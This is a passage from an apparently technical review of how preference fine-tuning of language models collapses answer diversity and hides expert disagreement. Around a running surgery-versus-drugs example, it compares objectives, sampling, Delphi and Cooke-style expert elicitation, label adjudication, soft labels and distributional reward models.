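Substituting this into the solution raises the starting probability to the power 1 + *b*/β. Suppose surgery and drugs are equally good, but the starting model recommends surgery 60% of the time and drugs 40% because more people have written about surgery. With *b* at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power is 6 and the probability of recommending surgery rises to 92%, although no evaluator thinks it is the better treatment.

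The test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of answers that evaluators had rated equally correct. The evaluators still tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, with *b* estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model used to measure typicality. These estimates use typicality per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more labels would not remove the bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward includes it.

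This explanation is compatible with the one based on β, since typicality can give an answer a small lead that optimisation then magnifies. But a method that only stops the magnification would still reproduce the preference for familiar text. Neither explanation accounts for the variety that models lose during supervised fine-tuning. It is also unclear how strongly surgeons share the preference for familiar text when they compare treatment plans.

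### Changing the objective

Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a reward for variety, and maximise the average of *r*(*y*) − ln π(*y*). The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. For surgery and drugs, this produces a 60/40 split regardless of the starting model.

Applied directly, this preference-matching objective gave too much probability to nonsense, because there are far more meaningless strings of tokens than sensible answers. The perplexity of one small model, OPT-1.3B, rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard method (natural text has low perplexity). The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers that the starting model was reasonably likely to produce. The remaining gap between the policy and the reward model's preferences, measured by KL divergence, was 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B, and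 0.68 instead of 1.16 for OPT-1.3B.

A policy can match the reward model without matching the specialists. With the scores fitted to all three treatments, the ideal preference-matching policy would recommend drugs 51% of the time, surgery 38% and waiting 11%, though none of the ten specialists ranks waiting first.

Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but give variety its own weight, α. For two answers, the probability of one that a share *p* of evaluators prefer is proportional to

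$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}.$$

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a model that starts out recommending drugs 90% of the time would recommend surgery 55% of the time after training, fairly close to the vote. When Mistral-7B was trained this way, the best results came from an α between the standard setting and 1, because quality fell at higher values.

Other remedies aim for a different mix of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that every answer above a quality threshold becomes equally likely, which would mean a 50/50 split between surgery and drugs. In their test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs produced both about equally often. The method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the answer's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards.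 A poor answer with a reward of 0.2 would still appear a quarter as often as a good one with a reward of 0.8. DivPO, described in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), changes the training data by selecting answers that are good but rare.

### Changing how the model picks an answer

Even a policy that keeps the 60/40 split can give everyone the same advice. If its answers open with the recommended treatment and the system always picks the most likely token, it will recommend surgery to every patient.

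Most systems can instead sample at random, adjusted by a setting called temperature. A temperature of *t* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results. At 0.6, the value in the Olmo tests, a 60/40 choice becomes 66/34. Those tests also sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reached 95%. Under that rule, a policy that gives surgery a 98.3% probability would never recommend drugs, because surgery alone exceeds 95%.

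Higher temperatures have the opposite effect. A temperature of 10 would turn 98.3% back into 60%, but temperature affects every token, including drug names and doses. Slocum and colleagues' DPO model was already producing strings of non-words at a temperature of 1.4.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a prompt that asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, which they call verbalized sampling. It kept the diversity of Tulu 3's poems at around 30% after DPO, nearly three times the figure for an ordinary prompt. When they used it to ask Claude 4 Sonnet for the names of American states, the model's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. On a medical question, probabilities that match web text might not match the specialists' vote.

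### When one answer is the right result

When a question has a correct answer, training is meant to concentrate the policy's responses on that answer. If four of the ten specialists have misread a scan, a policy that keeps the 60/40 split gives the wrong answer to four patients in ten, while one with β at 0.1 gives it to fewer than two in a hundred. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their model did worse with a high α. Evaluators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in its training data, and much of that disagreement was probably random error.

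Some of the variety that Olmo lost was mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the model had also lost good alternatives on that test.

Concentrating on one answer does harm if that answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every Olmo model was less accurate when it gave the most frequent of 16 answers than when it answered once, because the models had converged on the misconception. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that, after training on preferences, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions drew answers that all had the same meaning.

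The ideal policy depends only on the starting probabilities, the scores and β. A six-to-four vote gives surgery the same lead of ln 1.5 whether the four overlooked a scan or put more weight on the risk of dying during the operation. If a developer uses one β for all questions, lowering it removes more errors but also more legitimate dissent. Setting β separately for each question would help only if the developer knew which questions were contested.

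In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) try to make this distinction when the model answers. The model first sorts each prompt into one of eight types, from questions with one verifiable answer to requests for advice, and then gets an instruction to vary only what should vary for that type. This works well for telling a riddle from a sum, but "Should this patient have surgery?" is harder to sort because the wording is the same whether or not specialists agree.

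## Formal methods for combining experts' judgments

Dev and Eva got low scores because the algorithms judged reliability from the votes alone. Engineers, forecasters and medical panels have been combining expert judgments since at least the 1950s, and they mostly address this problem earlier, by controlling how experts answer. In structured expert elicitation, the organisers decide in advance what each expert must state, when she sees her colleagues' answers, and how to combine the judgments into one result.

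### Delphi and its stopping rule

In a Delphi study, experts exchange views in writing without knowing who holds which view:

1. The organisers draw up a list of questions or statements.
2. Each expert rates every item alone and can add comments.
3. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the ratings and arguments.
4. The experts rate the disputed items again.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until enough of the panel agrees or a set number of rounds is over.

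The protocol in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* uses Delphi to settle how researchers should report qualitative work with language models. Delphi's anonymity makes it harder for senior experts to sway the rest, but the facilitator still has a good deal of influence. The facilitator discards comments that seem irrelevant (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*), and these could include a minority's best argument.

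The stopping rule determines how much disagreement remains. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul et al., 2026) describes a three-round study in which 77 spine surgeons voted on what research on such surgery should report. An item passed with 75% support. Items with 50% to 75% went to another round, where they needed 66%. If our ten specialists voted on "surgery first" under these rules, it would go to another round with six votes in favour. It would then pass with 70% if one of the other four switched, and the organisers would record "no consensus" if nobody did. Only 58 of the 77 surgeons completed all three rounds, and if dissenters are more likely to drop out, agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind.

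When a question has no known answer, it is hard to tell whether later rounds of Delphi bring experts closer to the truth or only closer to each other. On questions with known answers, Delphi has done fairly well. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that it beat an average of independent answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They warned that laboratory versions of Delphi often differed from real expert panels.

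Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology with three language models in place of the experts. At every temperature setting, the models reached consensus on a larger share of the 180 questions than the human panel had, but a model's repeated answers resemble each other whether or not they are right.

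A Delphi study can preserve disagreement if its organisers publish the votes. The spine surgeons' published percentages cover 166 items, 68 of which did not reach consensus. İyigün and colleagues used all 166 to test GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons, but all three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons supported. Only one item showed the opposite pattern. Part of this bias towards endorsement came from the answer format, since two of the models endorsed fewer items when they had to reply with a single digit.

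### Recording judgments before and after discussion

Two other procedures let experts talk openly but make them commit to an answer first. In IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. The group then discusses the estimates to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, without having to agree. Afterward, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates. The Sheffield framework also starts with private judgments, but the group then settles on one probability distribution. This distribution should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so it need not match any member's view.

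Recording experts' votes both before and after discussion helps separate error from principled disagreement. If the discussion corrects an outdated death rate and some specialists then change their vote on treatment, the old figure explains part of the original split. If their votes stay the same, the specialists probably differ in how they weigh the risk. Someone using a dataset with only the final votes can't tell these cases apart.

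The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method goes further by treating disagreement as a result. A panel, often of nine physicians, rates a treatment for a given type of patient from 1 to 9, first alone and then again after a meeting. The method classifies the treatment as appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. It also classifies the treatment as uncertain if the panel is split, whatever the median. A panel of eight to ten usually counts as split if at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. If six of our specialists rate surgery 8 and four rate it 2, the median is 8, but the result is "uncertain" because the panel is split.

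*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) adapted this method to test AI medical advice. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases. An AI system commits an error if it omits an action with a score of 7 or more, or recommends one with a score of 3 or less. Actions scored from 4 to 6 are treated as open questions and carry no harm rating, so a system can recommend or omit them without being counted as causing harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians called it severe; otherwise it drops a level.

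The physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This figure excludes the uncertain actions, where one would expect the most disagreement. The researchers also included a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved it and its recommendations, so the benchmark probably contains fewer disputes than ordinary practice does.

### Cooke's classical model

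Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can accurately judge how much they know. Each expert answers target questions, which are the ones the organisers want answered, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For instance, Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024), in *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, asked what percentage of patients died within 30 days of hip surgery, among those aged 90 or older who walked unaided and had no dementia.

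An expert answers with three numbers, or quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let $s_i$ be the share of the *N* calibration questions for which the truth fell in interval *i*. The calibration score is

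$$P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected shares by at least this much. The best score is 1.

An expert could score well by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. In its simplest form, it compares her answer with a uniform spread over the plausible range. If $w_i$ is the width of interval *i* as a share of that range, her score on one question is

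$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{w_i},$$

and the organisers average it over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The organisers also look for the calibration threshold that gives the best combined result, and experts below it get no weight.

Suppose two experts answer 20 questions about death rates, with 0% to 100% as the plausible range.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
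|---|---|---|
| Number of true answers in each interval | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| Typical answer (three quantiles) | 5%, 25%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Information score | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Share of the weight | 97% | 3% |

The confident expert's answers are almost five times as informative, but her 90% ranges contained the truth only 12 times out of 20. Cooke designed the scores so that precision can't make up for poor calibration. Experts also get their best expected score in the long run by stating what they believe. A specialist with an unusual view therefore has no reason to hide it, though she would have one if she were scored on agreement with colleagues.

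### How well performance weights predict

A fair test must use questions that did not help to set the weights. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out calibration questions one at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights over equal weights. Cooke objected that this procedure was biased against performance weights. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) summarises a later check of 62 studies by Eggstaff and colleagues. Eggstaff's team divided each study's calibration questions in two in every possible way, set the weights on one part and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better overall, and their advantage grew as more questions were used to set them.

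The gain from performance weights is smaller under difficult conditions. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* on 72 experts who estimated for the World Health Organization how much disease comes from food. Performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of 112 panels, compared with 97% of 33 earlier studies. Both figures are biased toward performance weights, because the same questions set the weights and tested them. The WHO panels also shared many members, so they amount to far fewer than 112 independent tests.

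Only four of the 72 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical tests. Aspinall and colleagues attribute this to the experts answering remotely and never having done such an exercise before. Equal weights still gave acceptable calibration, because one expert's errors partly offset another's, but the combined ranges were wide. Performance weights more than doubled the average information score, from about 0.5 to 1.14, but slightly reduced calibration. Cooke, who invented the model, co-authored both the WHO evaluation and the commentary on the 62 studies, which provide much of this favourable evidence.

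### Two residents with 93% of the weight

The hip-fracture study had a small panel. Bui and colleagues described 16 frail patients to Dutch surgeons and surgical residents, who chose between surgery and palliative care without surgery. Fourteen people completed this part, and nine of them (four surgeons and five residents) also estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery and answered 14 calibration questions.

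Two residents had calibration scores of 0.53 and 0.32, and nobody else reached 0.05. They received 93% of the weight, and the other seven experts, including all four surgeons, shared the rest. For the patient at highest risk, the pooled estimate of the chance of death was 62.7% with equal weights and 50.8% with performance weights.

Bui and colleagues suspect that the weighted figure is too low. The true answers to the calibration questions ranged from 3.9% to 33.2%, so the residents had shown only that they could judge fairly ordinary risks, not those of a man with metastatic cancer, severe heart failure and kidney failure. Splitting the calibration questions into two parts would not have revealed this, because neither part would have included such patients.

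The participants also disagreed about treatment. Four surgeons recommended palliative care for 10 to 12 of the 16 patients, while four residents recommended it for three at most. Participants were often confident about the patients they disagreed on. Some of the disagreement came from different estimates of the risk, which ranged from 15% to 95% for two of the patients. But the choice also depends on how much a few more months of life are worth if the patient spends them in pain or confusion.

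Calibration questions cannot test that judgment, because no answer to it ever becomes known, so performance weights can rank experts on facts but not on values. If a developer applied the same weights to the treatment votes, two trainees would decide the trade-off for everyone. It would make more sense to weight only the estimates of the risk of death, show all the participants the pooled figure, and then count their votes on treatment equally.

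### Averaging probabilities without losing a warning

Suppose one expert gives a 0.9 probability that a patient will survive surgery, and another gives 0.2. A linear pool is the ordinary weighted average, so with equal weights it gives (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. A logarithmic pool takes the weighted average of the log-odds, or equivalently

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

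The experts' odds are 9 and 0.25. Their product is 2.25, its square root is 1.5, and odds of 1.5 mean a probability of 0.6.

Linear and logarithmic pools differ more when a minority sees a danger that others dismiss. If nine experts put the chance of a fatal reaction at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%, the linear pool gives 5.1%, which keeps the warning visible, and the logarithmic pool gives 0.2%. However, a single expert who declares the reaction impossible forces the logarithmic pool to zero, even if the other nine consider it likely. An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that, when all the experts interpret new evidence in the same way, it gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling.

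Either pool hides the split, as any average does. When experts give full distributions, a linear pool can keep two separate peaks, but averaging the experts' quantiles removes them. If half the experts give quantiles of 5%, 10% and 15%, and the other half give 50%, 60% and 70%, the averages are 27.5%, 35% and 42.5%, a range where no expert expected the answer to lie. Bamber and colleagues found that quantile averaging failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies. They also say that when experts form two schools whose ranges don't overlap, the organisers should normally go back and ask why.

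In *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, Colson, Adhikari and colleagues (2015) found a split among eight surgeons who repair obstetric fistulas, a childbirth injury. Some thought small district hospitals had the resources to treat one type of patient well, while others thought the doctors there lacked the skill. The researchers pooled all the answers into a single distribution but also published each surgeon's answer. Without the individual answers, a reader could have taken the wide range to mean that all eight surgeons were unsure.

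### The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting experts by their performance requires a track record. A rule by Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy doesn't, but each expert must also predict how many colleagues will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than the experts predicted.

Suppose the ten specialists must say whether an operation kills more than 5% of patients like this one. Six say no and expect 90% of their colleagues to say no. Four say yes because they have read a new study, but they know that few others have read it, so they expect 80% to say no. On average, the specialists predict that 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14% will say yes. Since 40% do, the rule picks "yes", the answer of the informed minority.

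The rule would give the same result if the four followed a discredited theory and knew that it was unpopular. It assumes that everyone reasons from the same picture of the world and differs only in the evidence they have seen, which is doubtful when experts belong to rival schools. It also does not make sense for values. If the specialists underestimate how many of their colleagues prefer drugs, the rule picks drugs, but a preference is not more correct because it is more common than expected.

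### Adjudication of medical labels

Builders of medical datasets usually rely on adjudication, in which experts label cases separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. Judged by that consensus, each specialist alone caught between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote caught 88%, with the other 12% identified only through discussion.

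Much of what discussion corrected was plain error. Three other ophthalmologists graded the photographs, and their majority differed from the consensus on 193 of them. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms (36%), which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and marks from dust or the lens (20%). But the retina specialists also found that the official definitions did not settle some borderline cases, and they agreed on more precise definitions.

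Better labels also made progress easier to see. When Krause and colleagues tested two AI models against the consensus, the older one scored 0.942 out of 1 for detecting moderate or worse disease, and the newer one scored 0.986. The improvement looked smaller against the specialists' majority vote.

Schaekermann and colleagues tried to reduce the social pressure in such discussions after pilot meetings in which dominant or apparently more expert members swayed the others. For the main study, they divided 36 sleep technologists into anonymous panels of three, which classified 10,349 half-minute stretches of sleep recordings. The panels disagreed on 4,543 of them. Each member then reviewed the disputed stretches in turn, saw the others' votes and reasons, and had to cite at least one rule from the official guidelines.

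After three rounds, 1,667 disagreements, or 37%, remained. Panels were more likely to stay divided if their members had different amounts of experience or had viewed the signal through different filters. The strongest predictor of continued disagreement was a dispute about whether a feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. Adjudication reduced the share of sleep that the panels classified as REM by up to 7.5 percentage points, which could affect a diagnosis. There was no independent answer against which to check whether the new figures were more accurate, and some members may simply have given in to the votes they saw.

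A final grade also does not show how hard it was to reach. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) shows two eye photographs that received the same grade after adjudication, although the doctors' first grades were unanimous for one and widely spread for the other. The discussion can be worth keeping too. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), non-specialists who read such discussions understood the reasons for a diagnosis better than those who only learned which of their labels were wrong.

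### Recent AI datasets

Dataset builders in 2026 often use adjudication to remove disagreement. In *CG-Probes* (2026), two oncologists graded 200 patient questions and disagreed about how sensitive the topic was on 101. In 100 of these, they disagreed about whether a physical emergency made a topic highly sensitive. They settled all 100 with a rule that it did not, and dropped one item they couldn't resolve. The rule makes the labels easier to reproduce, but a model trained on the final labels would not learn that the oncologists had read the scale differently.

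Other projects let one senior person decide or remove the disputed question. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist ruled on disagreements between two annotators, and the ruling became the correct answer. The study also recorded whether each conflict would have changed the patient's treatment. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of chatbots on lung disease that excluded every question without a stable reference answer. Such a test can't measure how a chatbot handles questions that divide specialists.

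A second adjudicator might also have ruled differently. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 834 passages from chatbots' medical answers that might contain a factual error. Most were included because annotators had disagreed with each other or with an AI judge. Adjudicators found many errors that the first annotators had missed. But two medical experts who adjudicated the same passage disagreed 19% of the time, and professional fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as another perspective on the data rather than the final truth. When they built reference labels to score error detectors, however, they too left out passages on which adjudicators disagreed.

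*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge medical urgency, records more of the disagreement. For 217 ambiguous cases, its adjudication prompt presents the case, then the emergency physicians' conflicting ratings. The adjudicator must give a verdict, name the clinical point that separates the ratings, and say what information would resolve it.

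## Soft labels and reward models that predict a spread

Pooling and adjudication usually produce one verdict or estimate per case. A developer who has kept the individual votes can instead train a classifier on the vote shares or train a reward model to predict a range of scores.

### Learning from vote shares

Let $q_k$ be the share of evaluators who chose verdict *k*, and $p_k$ the probability that a classifier gives it. Training on soft labels minimises

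$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k.$$

This is the same cross-entropy as in fine-tuning, so training on a 60/40 label pushes the classifier towards giving surgery 60%, while training on a majority label pushes it towards 100%. The choice of label can also change which classifier has the lower loss in testing. If one classifier gives surgery 99% and another gives it 60%, their losses are 0.01 and 0.51 against the majority label, but 1.85 and 0.67 against the soft label.

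Ten separate votes have the same effect in training as one soft label made from them, but ten are too few to measure the share for a single case accurately. The standard error for a panel of *n* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

the binomial formula that Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, apply to test scores. For a true share of 60%, it is 28 percentage points with three evaluators, 15 with ten and 5 with a hundred. A developer who wants to be within 10 points of the true share 95% of the time needs about 92 evaluators. Ten specialists who vote six to four could easily come from an evenly divided profession.

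*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) builds this doubt into the label by estimating a range of plausible shares instead of one. In a simple version, where every share is equally plausible beforehand, six votes to four for surgery give a 73% chance that most of the profession favours it, and sixty to forty give 98%. The extra votes make it clearer which treatment leads, but the profession remains divided. On photographs of skin conditions, the researchers found that scoring an AI against a single label severely overestimated its performance. Measured performance also shifted by several percentage points depending on how far they trusted the medical annotators.

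### Testing and predicting where doctors disagree

Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists, to test three other radiologists and several AI models against the majority. The three radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% when they split three to two. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were tested on finding support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with a score that combines missed findings and false alarms. They trailed the radiologists by more than 22 points on the unanimous cases but scored slightly higher on the split ones. An average over all the X-rays would hide how poorly the models did on the unanimous cases.

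Dermatology shows a similar pattern. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports that an AI's top three guesses included the right condition in 82% of cases where a panel of three dermatologists agreed, and in 63% of cases where all three differed. Dermatologists' accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists were less accurate, and agreed less with one another, on images that AI models had misclassified, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the images.

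Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, change the test score itself. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In their soft version, an image that 60% of annotators call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. With images sorted from the highest score to the lowest, and $q_i$ the share who call image *i* positive, it is

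$$\frac{\sum_i \sum_{j<i} q_j(1-q_i)}{\sum_i q_i \; \sum_i (1-q_i)}.$$

The researchers compared four image models on nine medical tasks, and the top-ranked model changed on several of them. Rankings by soft scores also varied less when the researchers resampled the annotations. Four models are too few to show how often rankings would change in practice, and the labels for three of the tasks came from students.

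Raghu and colleagues trained models to predict doctors' disagreement directly from photographs of the eye. Their main target was the chance that two randomly chosen doctors would give different grades, $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$, which is 0.48 for a 60/40 split. A developer could instead train a classifier on the vote shares and calculate this number from its output, but that overestimates disagreement when the doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two photographs look identical, but the patients' histories lead every doctor to grade one as mild and the other as severe. The classifier predicts 50/50 for both, which implies a disagreement of 0.5. The doctors agreed on each patient, so a model trained directly on disagreement would correctly predict zero.

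The direct method identified contested photographs with an AUROC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier (guessing gives 50%). The researchers also ranked photographs by how far doctors' individual grades differed from an adjudicated grade. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as rankings based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers' about as accurate as those based on four. The improvement is modest, but the labels came from doctors doing their own work.

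### A mean and a standard deviation

Reward models can also use vote shares. A model that gives each answer a single score can represent a 60/40 split only as a small gap between the two answers' scores (0.41 in favour of surgery). The gap is the same whether the specialists are divided or unsure.

A mean-variance reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, as if evaluators' scores followed a bell curve. The chance that an evaluator prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is then

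$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises −log of this probability for the preferred answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that a single score follows the Borda count, proposed this model as one form of distributional preference learning. The aim is to detect where information missing from the data has affected the votes.

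In the ten-specialist case, the model could give surgery a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 10, and give drugs and waiting means of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. It would then predict that 58% prefer surgery to drugs, 62% prefer surgery to waiting and nearly everyone prefers drugs to waiting. The real figures are 60%, 60% and 100%, and a single score per option missed each of them by about 18 points. The large standard deviation correctly marks surgery as the contested option. But the bell curve for surgery peaks at 3, a lukewarm view that none of the ten holds.

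Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a dataset by the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \text{average } \sigma^2}.$$

They tested it on chatbot conversations that raters had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, although the model wasn't given the instruction each rater had followed. The method can therefore detect that a dataset mixes two standards. However, the raters were judging chatbots rather than disputing a question in their own profession.

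### Two anchors for the scale

Comparisons alone leave the means and standard deviations poorly determined. Adding 100 to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10, changes no prediction. With only two answers, it's impossible to tell from the votes which one is contested. If surgery's mean is 0.5 higher than that of drugs, the model predicts a 60% preference for surgery whether the standard deviations are 2 for surgery and 0 for drugs, or 0 for surgery and 2 for drugs.

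Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two yes-or-no labels for individual answers, which record whether an answer passes a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal quantiles of the shares that pass, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

Say the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent". Seven of the ten specialists call surgery at least acceptable, and five of those call it excellent, so $z_1$ is 0.52 and $z_2$ is 0, which gives surgery a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Nine call drugs at least acceptable, and one of those calls them excellent, which gives drugs a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The predicted share who prefer surgery is then 60%, which matches the vote, and the larger standard deviation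 for surgery shows that it is the more contested treatment.

The formula fails for a fully polarised panel. If six specialists call surgery excellent and the other four call it unacceptable, 60% of the ratings pass each threshold, so $z_1 - z_2$ is zero and no bell curve fits.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM). The table gives the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, a standard test, for two of the datasets.

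| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| One score, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and variance, two anchors | 78.4% to 82.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 56% and 58%, below the 59% of a single-score model fitted to soft labels.

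The anchors in these experiments came from another reward model or an AI judge, not from experts. The researchers checked whether that model's score for each answer passed each threshold. The anchored models therefore received quality labels that the others did not, which could explain some of their higher accuracy. These labels also contain no disagreement between people, so part of the fitted spread reflects how hard the outside model's scores are to predict. A developer could avoid this by asking specialists whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

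### Ordered grades and several peaks

A reward model can also give each answer a probability for every grade on a scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calculates the chance that answer *a* gets a higher grade than answer *b* as

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_s p_a(s) \sum_{t<s} p_b(t),$$

and training maximises this probability for the preferred answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical model is similar but counts a tie as half a win.

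This format can fit the ten specialists' votes exactly. On a scale from 1 to 9, surgery gets a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 1, drugs always get a 5 and waiting always gets a 3. The numbers are still arbitrary, because a 6 and a 2 for surgery would fit equally well. One version of the method adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to give the scale a meaning.

Whether the model learns the two peaks depends on the labels. Training moves probability towards the top grade for preferred answers and towards the bottom grade for rejected ones. If the developer trains on every vote, some votes move surgery towards the top and others towards the bottom, so its predicted grades can keep both peaks. If the developer uses a majority label that prefers surgery to drugs, that comparison moves surgery only towards the top. The method was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models,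 but that doesn't show that its peaks correspond to real groups of evaluators.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each training step takes a recorded rating $r_0$ and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating survives. A network sees the noisy rating, the noise level and a representation of the prompt and answer, and learns to predict ε by minimising the squared error. To score a new answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. It repeats this 32 times to build up a distribution. If six specialists had rated surgery 4 out of 4 and the others had rated it 0, about 60% of the samples should land near 4 and the rest near 0.

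Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion model's samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, where 28% of answers had separate clusters of helpfulness ratings. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 for the diffusion model and 1.03 for each of three simple baselines: the overall distribution of ratings, one bell curve for all answers, and a single predicted score. For correctness, it was 0.85 for the diffusion model and 1.00 for the best baseline. But on two other measures of distance for correctness, the overall distribution of ratings did slightly better than the diffusion model.

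The model's helpfulness scores had more than one peak for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. Two peaks are therefore only a weak sign that raters split into two groups.

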